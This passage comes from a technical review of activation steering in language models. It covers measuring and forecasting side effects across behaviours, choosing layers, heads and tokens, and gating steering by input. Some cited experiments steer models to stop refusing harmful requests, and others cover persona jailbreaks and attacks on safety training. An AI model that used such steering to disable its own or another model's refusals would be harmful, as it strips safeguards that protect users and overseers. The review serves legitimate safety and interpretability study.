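For each direction, they found the widest range of steering strengths at which the text stayed readable, and generated four answers at each of five strengths on 96 prompts. The prompts covered six situations, including coding, upset users and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour can change only in situations where it could appear. For each prompt and behaviour, they fitted a straight line to the judge's scores against steering strength. The average slope over the prompts is one entry of the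 cross-effect matrix, *M*ᵢⱼ, the effect of steering behaviour *i* on behaviour *j*. Multiplying this slope by the width of the strength range gives the change in score over the whole range.

Each model needed about 128,000 answers. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant effect. The largest effect in Gemma-3-4B came from steering towards clear explanations of policy, which raised initiative by 1.09 points on the four-point scale. When Ong and colleagues rebuilt the matrix from each half of the prompts separately, the rank correlation between the two versions was 0.73 to 0.86, so the pattern is fairly stable.

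### Why similarity between directions is a poor guide

For many pairs of behaviours, steering towards either one affects the other. In 18% to 26% of those pairs, the two effects have opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. These reversals are unlikely to be noise, because across 200 random splits of the prompts, both signs reappeared in both halves for 95% to 100% of the opposite-sign pairs.

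A symmetric measure of similarity cannot predict both effects when steering along direction A changes B differently than steering along B changes A. The cosine between A and B is the same in either order, so any rule that forecasts from it must give one number for both effects. If the true effects are +0.3 and −0.3, a positive or negative forecast gets one of them wrong, and a forecast of zero misses both. The Gram matrix is also symmetric, so its overlaps cannot distinguish A's effect on B from B's effect on A.

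Cosines also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, point out that one could stretch the activations at a layer and undo the stretch in later layers without changing any output. The stretch would change the cosines between steering vectors but not the effect of a given push on the output.

In Ong and colleagues' data, the plain cosine explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the held-out variation in side effects. The best of five variants explained at most 23%, and the best variant differed between models, so a developer would need the measured matrix to know which one to use.

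The evidence on refusal is mixed. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine with the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. But *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that the same cosine predicted how much a vector changed the success rate of attacks on the model's safety training. The two studies measured different things, since Ong and colleagues scored refusal on ordinary and borderline prompts without any attack. In either case, a low cosine is only weak evidence that a vector will leave refusal unchanged.

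### One axis behind most of the side effects

A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each model's cross-effect matrix. The pattern runs from initiative, worked examples and step-by-step teaching at one end to punchy copy and minimal answers at the other. Ong and colleagues call it a trade-off between elaboration and terseness.

Under this pattern, each entry is approximately a product, *M*ᵢⱼ ≈ *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ, where *a*ᵢ is how far steering behaviour *i* pushes the model towards elaborate answers and *b*ⱼ is how much behaviour *j* rises when answers become more elaborate. This may explain some of the opposite signs. If steering for thoroughness produces longer answers with room for caveats, disclosure of uncertainty goes up. If steering for disclosure of uncertainty makes answers shorter, thoroughness goes down.

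The effect of response length on the judge's scores does not fully explain the axis. Length explains at most 19% of the variation in the matrix, and the axis remained after Ong and colleagues adjusted the scores for length. The axis is much weaker in unsteered text, where the main pattern explains only 9% to 10% of the variance. It resembles the shared push towards sounding opinionated in the climate study.

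Removing the axis leaves about half of the significant side effects largely unchanged. The axis is especially poor at summarising effects on safety behaviours. Most of the effect on these behaviours lies outside the axis in the two Gemma models, while in Qwen2.5-7B the axis accounts for about 60% of that effect.

### Forecasting side effects without steering

Measuring a full matrix is expensive, so Ong and colleagues built a forecast from ordinary, unsteered answers:

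1. Collect about 1,300 to 2,000 answers from the model, record the activations at the steered layer and at a layer four or five further on, and have the judge score the answers on all 67 behaviours.
2. For each behaviour *j*, fit a linear probe, a vector *r*ⱼ whose inner product with the later activation predicts the judge's score.
3. Fit a propagation map, a matrix *W* that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
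4. For a steering vector *v*ᵢ, forecast the effect on behaviour *j* as *r*ⱼ · (*Wv*ᵢ).

In the two-coordinate example, *W* would have the rows (1, 0) and (0.4, 1), the probe would be (0, 1), and the forecast would be 0.4, which is correct. Swapping the steered and affected behaviours can change the forecast, because the steered behaviour enters through its steering vector and the affected behaviour through its probe.

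To test the method, the researchers held out one steered behaviour at a time and compared the forecast ranking of its side effects with the measured one. The rank correlations were:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probes without the propagation map | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probes with the propagation map | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
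| Probes applied to the real shift, after steering | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Side effects copied from the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The forecast clearly beats the cosine but is far from the ceiling. The probes cause most of the shortfall, since replacing the forecast shift with the real one helped noticeably in only one model. The table covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes recognised reliably. On all 67, the correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30.

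The signs of the forecasts are more useful. Among the largest tenth of forecast effects, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would rise or fall in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. However, the cosine was right in 66% to 75% of cases on the same kind of test, and the difference could be due to chance. Opposite-sign pairs are a minority, so the cosine can still do well on the others. The forecast ranks effects better overall. It also covers more behaviours, because it needs only a probe for the affected behaviour, whereas the cosine needs a steering direction that works.

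The size of a side effect depends mainly on how easily the affected behaviour moves, regardless of which behaviour the developer steers. Ranking behaviours by their average change in the measured matrix identified the largest side effects better than the forecast did. When each method picked five behaviours per steering vector, 42% to 54% of the picks based on averages were among the model's largest effects, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast.

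*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) gives independent evidence that side effects are partly predictable. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and a developer can steer with one feature's direction. Duan predicted how cleanly 300 features would steer in each of four models, using properties such as how crowded each direction's neighbourhood is. The most useful property differed by model. In GPT-2-small, the features rated clean had fewer side effects and steadier effects. In Pythia-70M they had only steadier effects, and in Llama-3.1-8B they had only fewer side effects.

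### Choosing which directions to protect

A developer can use the forecast to choose the list of protected traits that the methods in the previous section take as given. The developer first runs it on the planned steering vector for a wide range of behaviours and marks the unwanted changes. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards minimal answers lowered the use of examples by 0.92 points and initiative by 0.90. A developer who wants short answers may accept both, but would probably not accept fewer warnings about risk. Behaviours that move easily in the model being steered, and safety behaviours where a small drop matters, belong on the list even if the forecast change is modest.

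The second step is to choose the vector to subtract. Since *r*ⱼ · (*Wv*) equals (*W*ᵀ*r*ⱼ) · *v*, the direction to protect at the steered layer is *W*ᵀ*r*ⱼ, the probe carried back through the map, which may differ from the behaviour's own steering direction. In the two-coordinate example, the probe carried back is (0.4, 1). Removing the component of (1, 0) along that direction leaves (0.86, −0.34), which the map sends to (0.86, 0) at the later layer. The protected trait no longer moves, and the target keeps 86% of its movement. Murphy and Brostow carry output directions for words back through an averaged Jacobian in the same way, which gives a first-order prediction of how a steering vector shifts every word's score.

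Ong and colleagues did not use their forecast to change a vector, so how much spillover this would remove in a real model is unknown. Each protected direction also weakens the target effect somewhat, so a short list is better. The direction for elaboration is an obvious candidate because many side effects lie along it, unless the developer is steering for something like thoroughness, which probably depends on it.

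The developer still has to steer the model and measure the listed behaviours, because roughly a quarter to a third of the forecast signs are wrong. A developer who already has a measured matrix for the model should start from the side effects of the most similar behaviour in that matrix, because these were a better guide than the forecast in all three models.

The map can also help compare whole vectors. The length of *Wv*, with *v* scaled to length 1, had a rank correlation of 0.51 to 0.79 with a vector's total side effects. Part of that correlation reflects the different strengths at which the researchers ran the vectors. After adjusting for strength, the correlation was 0.27 to 0.60.

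### Weighting the disturbance by ordinary activations

*COAST*, the method in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, needs no list of protected traits. It starts from the change that steering causes along some other feature direction *f*, which is *f* · (*x* − *h*) if steering moves the activation from *h* to *x*. Squaring this and averaging over all the other features gives the collateral damage:

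damage = (*x* − *h*)ᵀ Σ (*x* − *h*)

Nobody can list all the features, so the method estimates Σ as the average of *hh*ᵀ over the model's activations on 100,000 tokens of web text. It then penalizes moving along a direction where activations are usually large more than moving the same distance along one where they are usually small.

COAST keeps the activation's length fixed and requires a chosen cosine with the target direction. Many activations satisfy both conditions. If changes in every direction were equally damaging, the best choice would be to rotate the activation straight towards the target, a method known as Slerp. COAST starts from the Slerp result and moves sideways, keeping the cosine constant, to where the weighted damage is lower. In the experiments, it took a single step, and text generation was 0.9% to 4% slower than without steering.

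The experiments steered four models to stop refusing harmful requests. The target effect was the share of such requests the model complied with, and the side effect was lost accuracy on six small benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. COAST was up to 20% more accurate than plain vector addition at the same target effect. Compared with Slerp, though, the results were nearly level:

| Model | Target effect, Slerp | Target effect, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
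|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

COAST keeps almost all of the target effect, but its weighting adds little. Most of its gain over plain addition probably comes from keeping the activation's length fixed and turning the activation less when it has little to do with the target direction, both of which Slerp also does.

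In Qwen2.5-14B, higher damage scores closely tracked lower accuracy, with a correlation stronger than −0.9 on every benchmark. But those comparisons included many steering strengths, and stronger steering would raise almost any measure of damage while lowering accuracy. The study did not test whether other traits changed. Σ measures how large activations usually are in each direction, which may differ from how strongly later layers respond to that direction. A rarely used direction could matter a great deal for refusal or honesty.

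### Steering a model after fine-tuning

Forecasts and weights computed on one version of a model may not hold for the next. In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a 2025 workshop paper, Raedler, Li and colleagues compared steering against social stereotypes in pretrained and fine-tuned models. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the difference did not show in aggregate scores. They hypothesise that fine-tuning concentrates the activations along fewer directions, so that unrelated behaviours become entangled.

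A developer who fine-tunes a model and then steers it should therefore extract the direction again and refit the probes, the map and Σ on the new version. The refit needs only a couple of thousand unsteered answers.

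## Choosing the layers, attention heads and token positions to steer

The methods described so far are for choosing which vector to add. A developer also has to choose which tokens to read activations from when extracting the vector, which layer or part of a layer to add it to, and which tokens to add it to. There is much more evidence on how these choices affect the target trait and the quality of the writing than on how they affect other traits.

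### Which tokens to extract the direction from

Researchers can record activations while the model reads a prompt that asks for the trait, an answer that displays it, or both. They can then keep the activation at the last token or average over all the tokens. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared the six combinations on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They steered towards 20 targets: 11 everyday things to mention, such as cats or coffee, seven moods and styles, refusing every request, and talking nonsense. A steered answer counted as a success if it showed the target and was still readable. The average success rates were:

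| Text the model reads | Last token | Average over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

Answers alone were the worst source of steering vectors, even though they contain the behaviour. Ye and colleagues argue that a useful activation comes from a point where the model is about to produce the behaviour, such as the end of a prompt. They tested this on 16 tasks, such as giving antonyms. Vectors taken just before the model gave the antonym steered far better than vectors taken from text that already included it.

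Personality traits follow the ranking less closely. A cheerful model has to stay cheerful until the end of its answer, so the answer tokens also contain preparation for the cheerful text still to come. For the seven moods and styles in Gemma-2-9B, using the ordinary difference of averages, steering succeeded 96.9% of the time when averaging over prompt and answer, 93.4% with the last prompt token, and 67.0% when averaging over the answer alone. For trait edits, including the prompt seems to matter more than whether one averages over prompt and answer or uses only the last prompt token.

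Ye and colleagues also subtract the activation for the same final question and opening words of the answer, without the instruction and examples that ask for the target. This "tail subtraction" cancels the chat format and the content of the question. With averaged vectors, using it instead of subtracting ordinary contrasting prompts raised success from 60% to 86% in Gemma and from 35% to 55% in Llama.

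Ye and colleagues scored only the target behaviour, so they did not test whether this cleaner extraction also reduces spillover. The climate study suggests that any reduction would be limited, because the shared push towards sounding opinionated came from the persona instructions, and tail subtraction does not remove such instructions.

### Scoring candidate layers

*TopoSteer* (2026) reports that in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering at early layers did almost nothing, steering at layer 15 helped, and steering at some other layers was worse than not steering. The usual way to find a good layer is to try them all and keep the one with the largest target effect. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, did this for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, in four models:

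1. Steer at every layer with coefficients of +1 and −1, and find the layer where the two differ most in the probability that the model gives to the answer option showing the behaviour.
2. Test the nine layers around it at a range of strengths.
3. Keep the layer with the largest combined increase and decrease.

The chosen layers were 35% to 52% of the way through three of the models but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B, so a layer that suits one model may not suit another.

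This procedure ignores side effects. Raj measured them separately, by steering each behaviour at seven depths and recording the change in the other six, always with a vector 20% as long as a typical activation. The average change was about 3.6 percentage points at 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.6 and 1.6 points at the other depths. In a 32-layer model, 42% is layer 13, which the procedure selected for five of the seven behaviours in Llama 2.

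The layer with the largest target effect may also have the most spillover. It may still be a reasonable choice if the target effect is larger there by at least the same proportion. To check this, a developer would have to compare the ratio of side effects to target effect at each candidate layer.

Raj limited side effects when choosing the steering strength by rejecting any strength that lowered accuracy too much on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. With a tolerance of 3 points, accuracy on a separate set of maths word problems still fell by 10.2 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in only 14 of 56 cases. Settings chosen on multiple-choice questions also carried over unevenly to free text. Sycophancy rose and fell as intended, but the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 out of 4 whichever way Raj steered.

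Pan and colleagues chose their layers by how accurately a classifier could recognise questions about each value. This is a weak criterion for steering because recognising a value differs from stressing it. In the 8B model, the accuracy also varied by less than 0.02 between layers 12 and 24, which gives little reason to prefer one of those layers over another. Their inverse-Gram correction improved the net steering effect at all three layers where they tested it, so that result does not depend on the choice of layer.

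### Combining a fixed layer with one chosen for each prompt

Bhandari and colleagues, in the Big Five study, steer at two layers at once. To choose the first, they add a very small multiple of the trait vector at each layer while the model reads neutral prompts, and compare the next-token probabilities with and without it. The score for a layer is a weighted sum of three measures:

- the length of the difference between the two lists of probabilities
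- the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another
- how often the most probable token changes

The highest-scoring layer becomes the fixed layer for that trait. The second layer varies by prompt and is the one where steering shifts the output scores most. The fixed layer gets 80% of the steering and the second layer gets 20%.

They compared this hybrid with each half on its own. The figures below are the average difference in score between steering a trait up and steering it down, on the same five-point scale as before. The last Gemma figure is recomputed from the trait scores because the printed average of 1.8 does not match them.

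| Layer choice | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 2.64 | 2.80 |
| Fixed layer only | 1.47 | 2.06 |
| Prompt's layer only | 0.98 | 1.60 |

Steering at both layers gives a large gain, which is surprising in places. For neuroticism in Llama, the gap was 1.75 with the fixed layer alone, 0.20 with the prompt's layer alone and 3.00 with both. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a small push at a sensitive layer shapes the opening of an answer, which then shapes the rest. They also found that giving the prompt's layer more than about 30% of the steering weakened both the trait and the model's general ability.

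The hybrid's effect on fluency depended on the direction of the edit. In Llama, raising any trait except neuroticism changed the fluency score by at most 0.3 points out of 5. Lowering conscientiousness took it from 4.7 to 3.4, and raising neuroticism took it from 4.3 to 3.4. These scores may not measure fluency, because the fluency prompt printed in the paper asks the judge to rate the personality trait. The prompt may be a misprint, since the fluency scores do not follow the trait scores. On two multiple-choice benchmarks, the hybrid lowered accuracy by up to 6 points in Llama and 9 in Ministral-8B.

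For containment, the main weakness is the layer score. All three measures rate a layer higher for any change in the model's output, related to the trait or not, so a layer where slight steering disrupts all of the model's behavior would score well.

The study scored only the steered trait, so it could not have detected spillover into other traits. One published sample answer suggests such spillover, though it is a single example. Steered towards low conscientiousness, Llama was asked about writing an essay and replied in part, "I'll probably fail! Everyone fails at these things! I can't even think straight!" That sounds at least as neurotic as careless, and the directions for conscientiousness and neuroticism are partly opposed (cosine −0.41).

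### Giving each trait its own layer

Van der Weij and colleagues proposed in 2024 changing several traits by adding each trait's vector at a different layer, so that the vectors interfere less. In Pan and colleagues' main comparison on climate values, this method had a target effect of 50.6% and spillover of 49.1%. Its net steering effect was 1.5 points, compared with 5.9 for uncorrected steering at a single layer.

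Adding two trait vectors at different layers probably does little to limit spillover between them, because the residual stream carries a vector forward. A vector added at layer 8 is still largely present at layer 12, where the second is added. If the two overlap, their sum moves the activation along both traits much as if they had been added at the same layer. Pan and colleagues found that the overlaps between their directions hardly changed from layer to layer, so moving a vector to another layer does not avoid them.

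Their experiments are a weaker test than the 1.5 points suggests. In the main comparison they steered towards one value at a time, so there was no second vector for the layers to keep separate. The low score probably came from assigning some values to poor layers. They also tried all 24 ways of assigning the four values to four layers and found no real difference. But they used a steering coefficient of 3, and by their own account a coefficient of 5 is already at the noise floor. A fair test would steer two or more values together at full strength. Until someone runs that test, using separate layers is an unproven way to contain spillover, and the inverse-Gram correction has better evidence.

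### Steering three attention heads

Each layer of a language model has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The attention block has parallel units called heads, 28 per layer in Qwen2.5-7B and 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) propose steering only the few heads where a trait first appears. They reason that the residual stream mixes the output of every earlier component, so a vector extracted there also picks up unrelated information.

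Izawa and colleagues located what they call style modulation heads in two steps. First, they extracted trait directions at every layer and compared them. In Qwen, the direction changed gradually, turned sharply after the attention block of layer 20, and then stayed nearly constant. In Llama, the turn came at layer 14. Second, they extracted a direction from each head's output in that layer and took its inner product with the direction for the whole attention block. In each model, the same three heads scored far above the rest for all six traits tested: evil, sycophancy, hallucination, humour, passion and a defeatist "loser" persona.

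As a check, they prompted Qwen to display a trait and set the output of the high-scoring heads to zero, first in layer 20 and then in two other layers. The trait scores fell sharply, while coherence and general knowledge held steady. Zeroing random heads had no such effect.

They then steered at five sites with a range of strengths and had a judge score each set of answers from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Plotting one score against the other gives a trade-off curve for each site. They summarised each curve by averaging the best trait scores at each level of coherence from 80 upwards. This comparison is fair because weak steering alone cannot give a site a high average. The table below shows three of the 24 comparisons, and higher is better in each column.

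| Steering site | Raising humour, Qwen | Raising hallucination, Llama | Suppressing humour, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 | 26.4 | 40.7 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 | 56.3 | 94.0 |
| Whole attention output | 28.9 | 36.3 | 89.1 |
| Three heads | 60.7 | 38.5 | 100.0 |
| Three heads plus opposing heads | 41.1 | 25.9 | 88.7 |

Steering the three heads worked best in 11 of 12 comparisons in Qwen and 9 of 12 in Llama. Llama's exceptions were all attempts to raise evil, sycophancy or hallucination, where steering the residual stream after attention worked best. Raising these traits through the heads also sometimes reduced general knowledge and instruction-following more than steering the residual stream did. In two larger models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-30B, Izawa and colleagues found similar heads spread over several layers, so larger models may require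 steering more heads.

This is good evidence that steering a few heads protects coherence, which ordinary benchmarks track poorly. When Izawa and colleagues steered Qwen's residual stream, accuracy on general knowledge barely changed even after the text became incoherent. But spillover also includes changes in other traits, and a model can become more flattering or more callous in clear prose. Izawa and colleagues scored each steered model on the intended trait and not on the other five. Since all six traits run through the same heads, there is little reason to assume that steering those heads for humour would leave sycophancy unchanged. The direction of the vector would still have to separate the traits, so a developer could combine head steering with projection or the inverse-Gram correction, though neither study tested that combination.

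### Which tokens receive the vector

A developer can add the vector at every prompt token, at the last prompt token only, at every token the model writes, or everywhere. Even a single steered token can affect the whole answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains that later tokens attend to the changed activation, and the words the model then writes become context for the next ones. Steering while the model writes also changes each new token's activation directly.

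The same coefficient produces edits of very different strength depending on which tokens are steered. In its experiments on a Llama model, *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) used a maximum coefficient of 3 when steering all tokens, 5 when steering all prompt tokens, and 80 when steering only the last prompt token or only the generated tokens. Comparing positions at one fixed coefficient would therefore mostly compare strong edits with weak ones.

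Steering fewer of the generated tokens damages the text less. In *Right Token, Right Time* (2026), steering Llama-3.1-8B away from toxicity at every token raised perplexity on ordinary instructions from 23.0 to 48.6. Steering at a fifth of the tokens raised it only to 27.2, and the share of repeated phrases fell from 0.12 to 0.03. But the answers did not follow instructions noticeably better. A judge preferred them to the unsteered answers 39.6% of the time, compared with 38.4% when every token was steered.

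Part of the improvement in perplexity may come from weaker steering, and perplexity does not measure spillover into other traits. Bhandari, Izawa, Raj, Ye and their colleagues all steered the tokens the model writes, so their results cannot show whether steering other positions would have changed other traits less.

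## Steering only on the inputs that need it

If a developer adds a steering vector to every answer, its side effects also appear in every answer, including the many that didn't need the edit. Gating limits these side effects by using a detector to examine the input or the current activation and steering only when the detector fires.

### Conditional activation steering

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use two vectors. One, *d*, changes the behaviour, as in ordinary steering. The other, the condition vector *c*, marks a kind of input. Their aim was to make models refuse harmful requests and still answer the rest, and they built the gate as follows:

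1. Collect prompts that meet the condition and prompts that do not. They used 4,050 machine-written harmful requests in 45 categories and paired each with an ordinary instruction.
2. Run both sets through the model and average each prompt's activations over its tokens, layer by layer.
3. At each layer, subtract the overall mean and take the first principal component as the condition vector.
4. Search the first half of the layers for the layer, threshold and direction of comparison that best separate the two sets, as measured by the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses.
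5. When a user sends a prompt, compare its activation with *c*. If it passes the threshold, add *αd* for every token of the answer.

In symbols:

*h′* = *h* + *f*(*s*) *αd*, where *f*(*s*) = 1 if *s* > *θ* and 0 otherwise

Here *s* is the cosine between the activation *h* and its projection onto *c*, which equals the absolute value of the cosine between *h* and *c*. (In practice, Lee and colleagues first pass the projection through tanh, a squashing function.) The gate can also fire when *s* is below a threshold instead of above it. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the gate checks layer 7 and fires when *s* is below 0.048. Thresholds do not carry over between models, since useful values lay between 0 and 0.1 in Hermes 2 Pro and between 0.4 and 0.6 in Zephyr.

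The check happens only once, while the model processes the prompt. A false alarm therefore steers the whole answer, and a model that goes wrong halfway through an answer gets no correction.

Developers can join several conditions with "or". They can also reverse a condition so that the model refuses everything except, say, health questions. Every added condition brings its own false alarms, so five conditions that each fire wrongly on 2% of ordinary inputs could together fire wrongly on up to 10%.

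### The arithmetic of a gate

Lee and colleagues tested seven models on 500 harmless and 450 harmful requests. The refusal rates for Hermes 2 Pro were:

| Steering | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 19.3% |
| On every request | 91.8% | 98.0% |
| Only when the gate fires | 2.4% | 83.3% |

Let *p* be the false-positive rate, the share of ordinary inputs on which the gate fires, and let *m* be the miss rate, the share of relevant inputs on which it does not. If the gate's mistakes have nothing to do with how strongly steering affects an input, then:

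average spillover on ordinary inputs = *p* × spillover with steering always on

average target effect on relevant inputs = (1 − *m*) × target effect with steering always on

The gate's false-positive rate *p* and miss rate *m* can be calculated from the table. Constant steering raised refusal of harmless requests by 90.8 points and gated steering raised it by 1.4, so *p* is about 1.5%. For harmful requests the increases were 78.7 and 64.0 points, so *m* is about 19%. The same calculation for the other models gives false-positive rates from 0.3% to 7% and miss rates from 17% to 24%. The exception is Qwen 1.5 32B, for which the formula gives no sensible miss rate because the gated model refused slightly more harmful requests than the constantly steered one.

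This was an easy test for a detector. The harmful test requests came from the same benchmark that the training requests were modeled on, and the harmless ones were plain instructions, such as naming two countries that use the euro. Requests that only sound harmful would probably cause more false alarms.

Suppose a developer wants a gentler tone with upset users, who account for 500 of every 10,000 conversations. Steering raises gentleness by 1.0 point on some scale but also lowers the model's willingness to correct mistakes by 0.4. The gate has a false-positive rate of 3% and a miss rate of 20%.

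The gate fires in 400 of the 500 conversations with upset users and in 285 of the other 9,500. Responses to upset users become 0.8 points gentler on average. Among everyone else, the average loss of candour falls from 0.4 to 0.012. But every steered conversation still has the full 0.4 loss, and 42% of them (285 of 685) are with people who were not upset.

Gating the steering improves the ratio of target effect to spillover on ordinary inputs by a factor of (1 − *m*)/*p*, where *m* is the gate's miss rate and *p* is its false-positive rate. Here the factor is about 27. Weaker steering, or a gate that fired at random, would shrink both effects equally and leave the ratio unchanged. Halving the false-positive rate doubles the factor, while halving the miss rate raises it by only an eighth here.

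The threshold for steering should reflect how rare the relevant inputs are. Lee and colleagues chose their threshold using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which amounts to assuming that half of all traffic needs steering. If only one conversation in twenty needed it, the same threshold would produce many more false alarms for each correct detection. A developer could instead choose the threshold using a realistic mix of inputs, and accept that it will miss more of the inputs that need steering.

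### Graded and finer gates

An on/off gate treats a doubtful case like a certain one. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, replace the switch with a dial. At each steered layer, they train a logistic classifier to separate activations on unwanted text from activations on text that should stay as it is. The classifier's output, *g*(*h*), is a number between 0 and 1, computed separately for every token, and it sets the strength:

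*h′* = *h* + *g*(*h*) *αd*

The formula is for plain vector addition, but the same way of adjusting steering strength works with other steering methods. The classifiers needed only 32 sentences of each kind. Each layer's classifier takes in activations already steered at earlier layers, so if the early steering has worked, the later layers steer less.

They tested this on toxic language. For each method, they reported the lowest toxicity it could reach without raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by more than 5% or lowering accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by more than 3%:

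| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5% | 18.5% | 29.4% |
| Conditional activation steering | 11.5% | 14.1% | 11.1% |
| Vector addition, no gate | 13.7% | 4.5% | 14.2% |
| Vector addition, graded gate | 8.6% | 3.5% | 9.8% |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the gate. The graded gate helped in all three models, and because the damage was capped, the gain appears as a stronger target effect. In Gemma, the on/off method did much worse than adding a vector everywhere, so a poorly fitting gate can be worse than no gate.

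Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, go a step finer and gate each coordinate of the vector. A coordinate receives steering only if it passes two tests:

- **Separability**, computed once in advance. The coordinate's values must clearly differ between wanted and unwanted text. With 700 examples of each kind, a randomly chosen unwanted example must have the higher value less than about 39% or more than about 61% of the time.
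- **Current value**, computed at every token. The coordinate's present value must be more probable under the unwanted text than under the wanted text, with a bell curve fitted to each.

GAPS runs on top of a token-level gate. In Gemma-3-4B, 6.52% of the unsteered continuations were toxic. Under a similar cap on damage, dynamic scaling lowered this to 3.52%, and adding GAPS lowered it to 0.48%. In Qwen3-1.7B, dynamic scaling lowered the rate from 6.42% to 4.06%, and adding GAPS lowered it to 2.32%, but adding only the current-value test lowered it to 1.86%. Across two models, two token-level gates and two tasks, the best variant always included the current-value test. That test assumes that wanted and unwanted text are equally likely beforehand, as Lee and colleagues' choice of threshold does. Fereidouni and colleagues suggest lowering the prior probability of unwanted text where most contexts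 are benign.

Gating by coordinate changes the direction of the steering vector, which is a drawback for trait edits. Suppose a developer has made a steering vector, (1, 1), perpendicular to a protected direction, (1, −1). If the gate switches off the second coordinate, the model receives (1, 0), which moves the activation along the protected direction. Since the set of active coordinates changes from token to token, projecting out the protected direction in advance doesn't guarantee that the gated vector stays perpendicular to it. The developer would have to repeat the projection after the gate, which would put some steering back into coordinates the gate had switched off.

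### Steering only up to a set level

A gate can also limit how far steering goes. Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, steer towards one of ten basic human values, such as security or tradition. For each value, they train a classifier on activations, with weights *w* and offset *b*, and use *v* = *w*/|*w*| as the direction. A separate text classifier judges whether the user's question concerns the value at all. If it does, and the activation classifier's probability for the value is below a chosen level *P*₀, they add just enough of *v* to reach that level:

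strength = (logit(*P*₀) − *w* · *h* − *b*) / |*w*|

The logit converts the probability back into the classifier's raw score. An activation that already expresses the value strongly enough gets nothing.

Jin and colleagues measured how much steering reduced accuracy on four MMLU subjects that they considered unrelated to the ten values. Llama-2-7B scored 0.476 unsteered, 0.272 with steering on every question and 0.455 with the gate. Guessing among four options scores 0.25, so ungated steering at this strength left the model only slightly better than chance. By the arithmetic above, the loss that remains with the gate corresponds to steering about 10% of the questions. One of the four subjects was business ethics, so steering some of those questions may have been reasonable.

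*Activation capping* sets a floor in the same way but needs no separate detector. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies it to the direction that separates a model's default assistant persona from the characters it can play. If *v* is that direction, scaled to length 1, and *τ* is the floor, the update is:

*h′* = *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

If capping sets a floor of 10, an activation of 7 rises by 3 and an activation of 12 doesn't change. Capping at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen3-32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training by assigning a role) by nearly 60%, with no loss on four capability benchmarks. The 60% figure comes from the best of many settings compared on the same tests, so it is probably slightly too high.

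The floor depends on the inputs used to set it. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted the same direction in 31 languages in Qwen3-32B. Its cosine with the English version ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. In all 30 other languages, the model's average default activation lay below the floor calibrated on English. Capping would therefore alter ordinary answers in those languages, most of all in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not run the capped model in this comparison, so we don't know how much its behaviour would change. Even so, a developer should calibrate and test a gate in every language the model supports.

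A gate that relies on the trait direction can also switch off too early. In *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of how models' personas drift over long coding sessions, steering moved Qwen3-32B's activations back towards the assistant end of the same direction. More steering moved them further, but the judge's scores for the model's behaviour did not recover. A cap would stop steering once the activation reached the floor, even though the behaviour had not recovered. The experiment steered at only one layer, while capping works across several, so it suggests this risk but doesn't show that capping fails.

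### Training the model to tolerate steering

False alarms matter less if steering does little harm to ordinary answers. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, fine-tuned a model for this before steering it, a method they call KL-then-steer:

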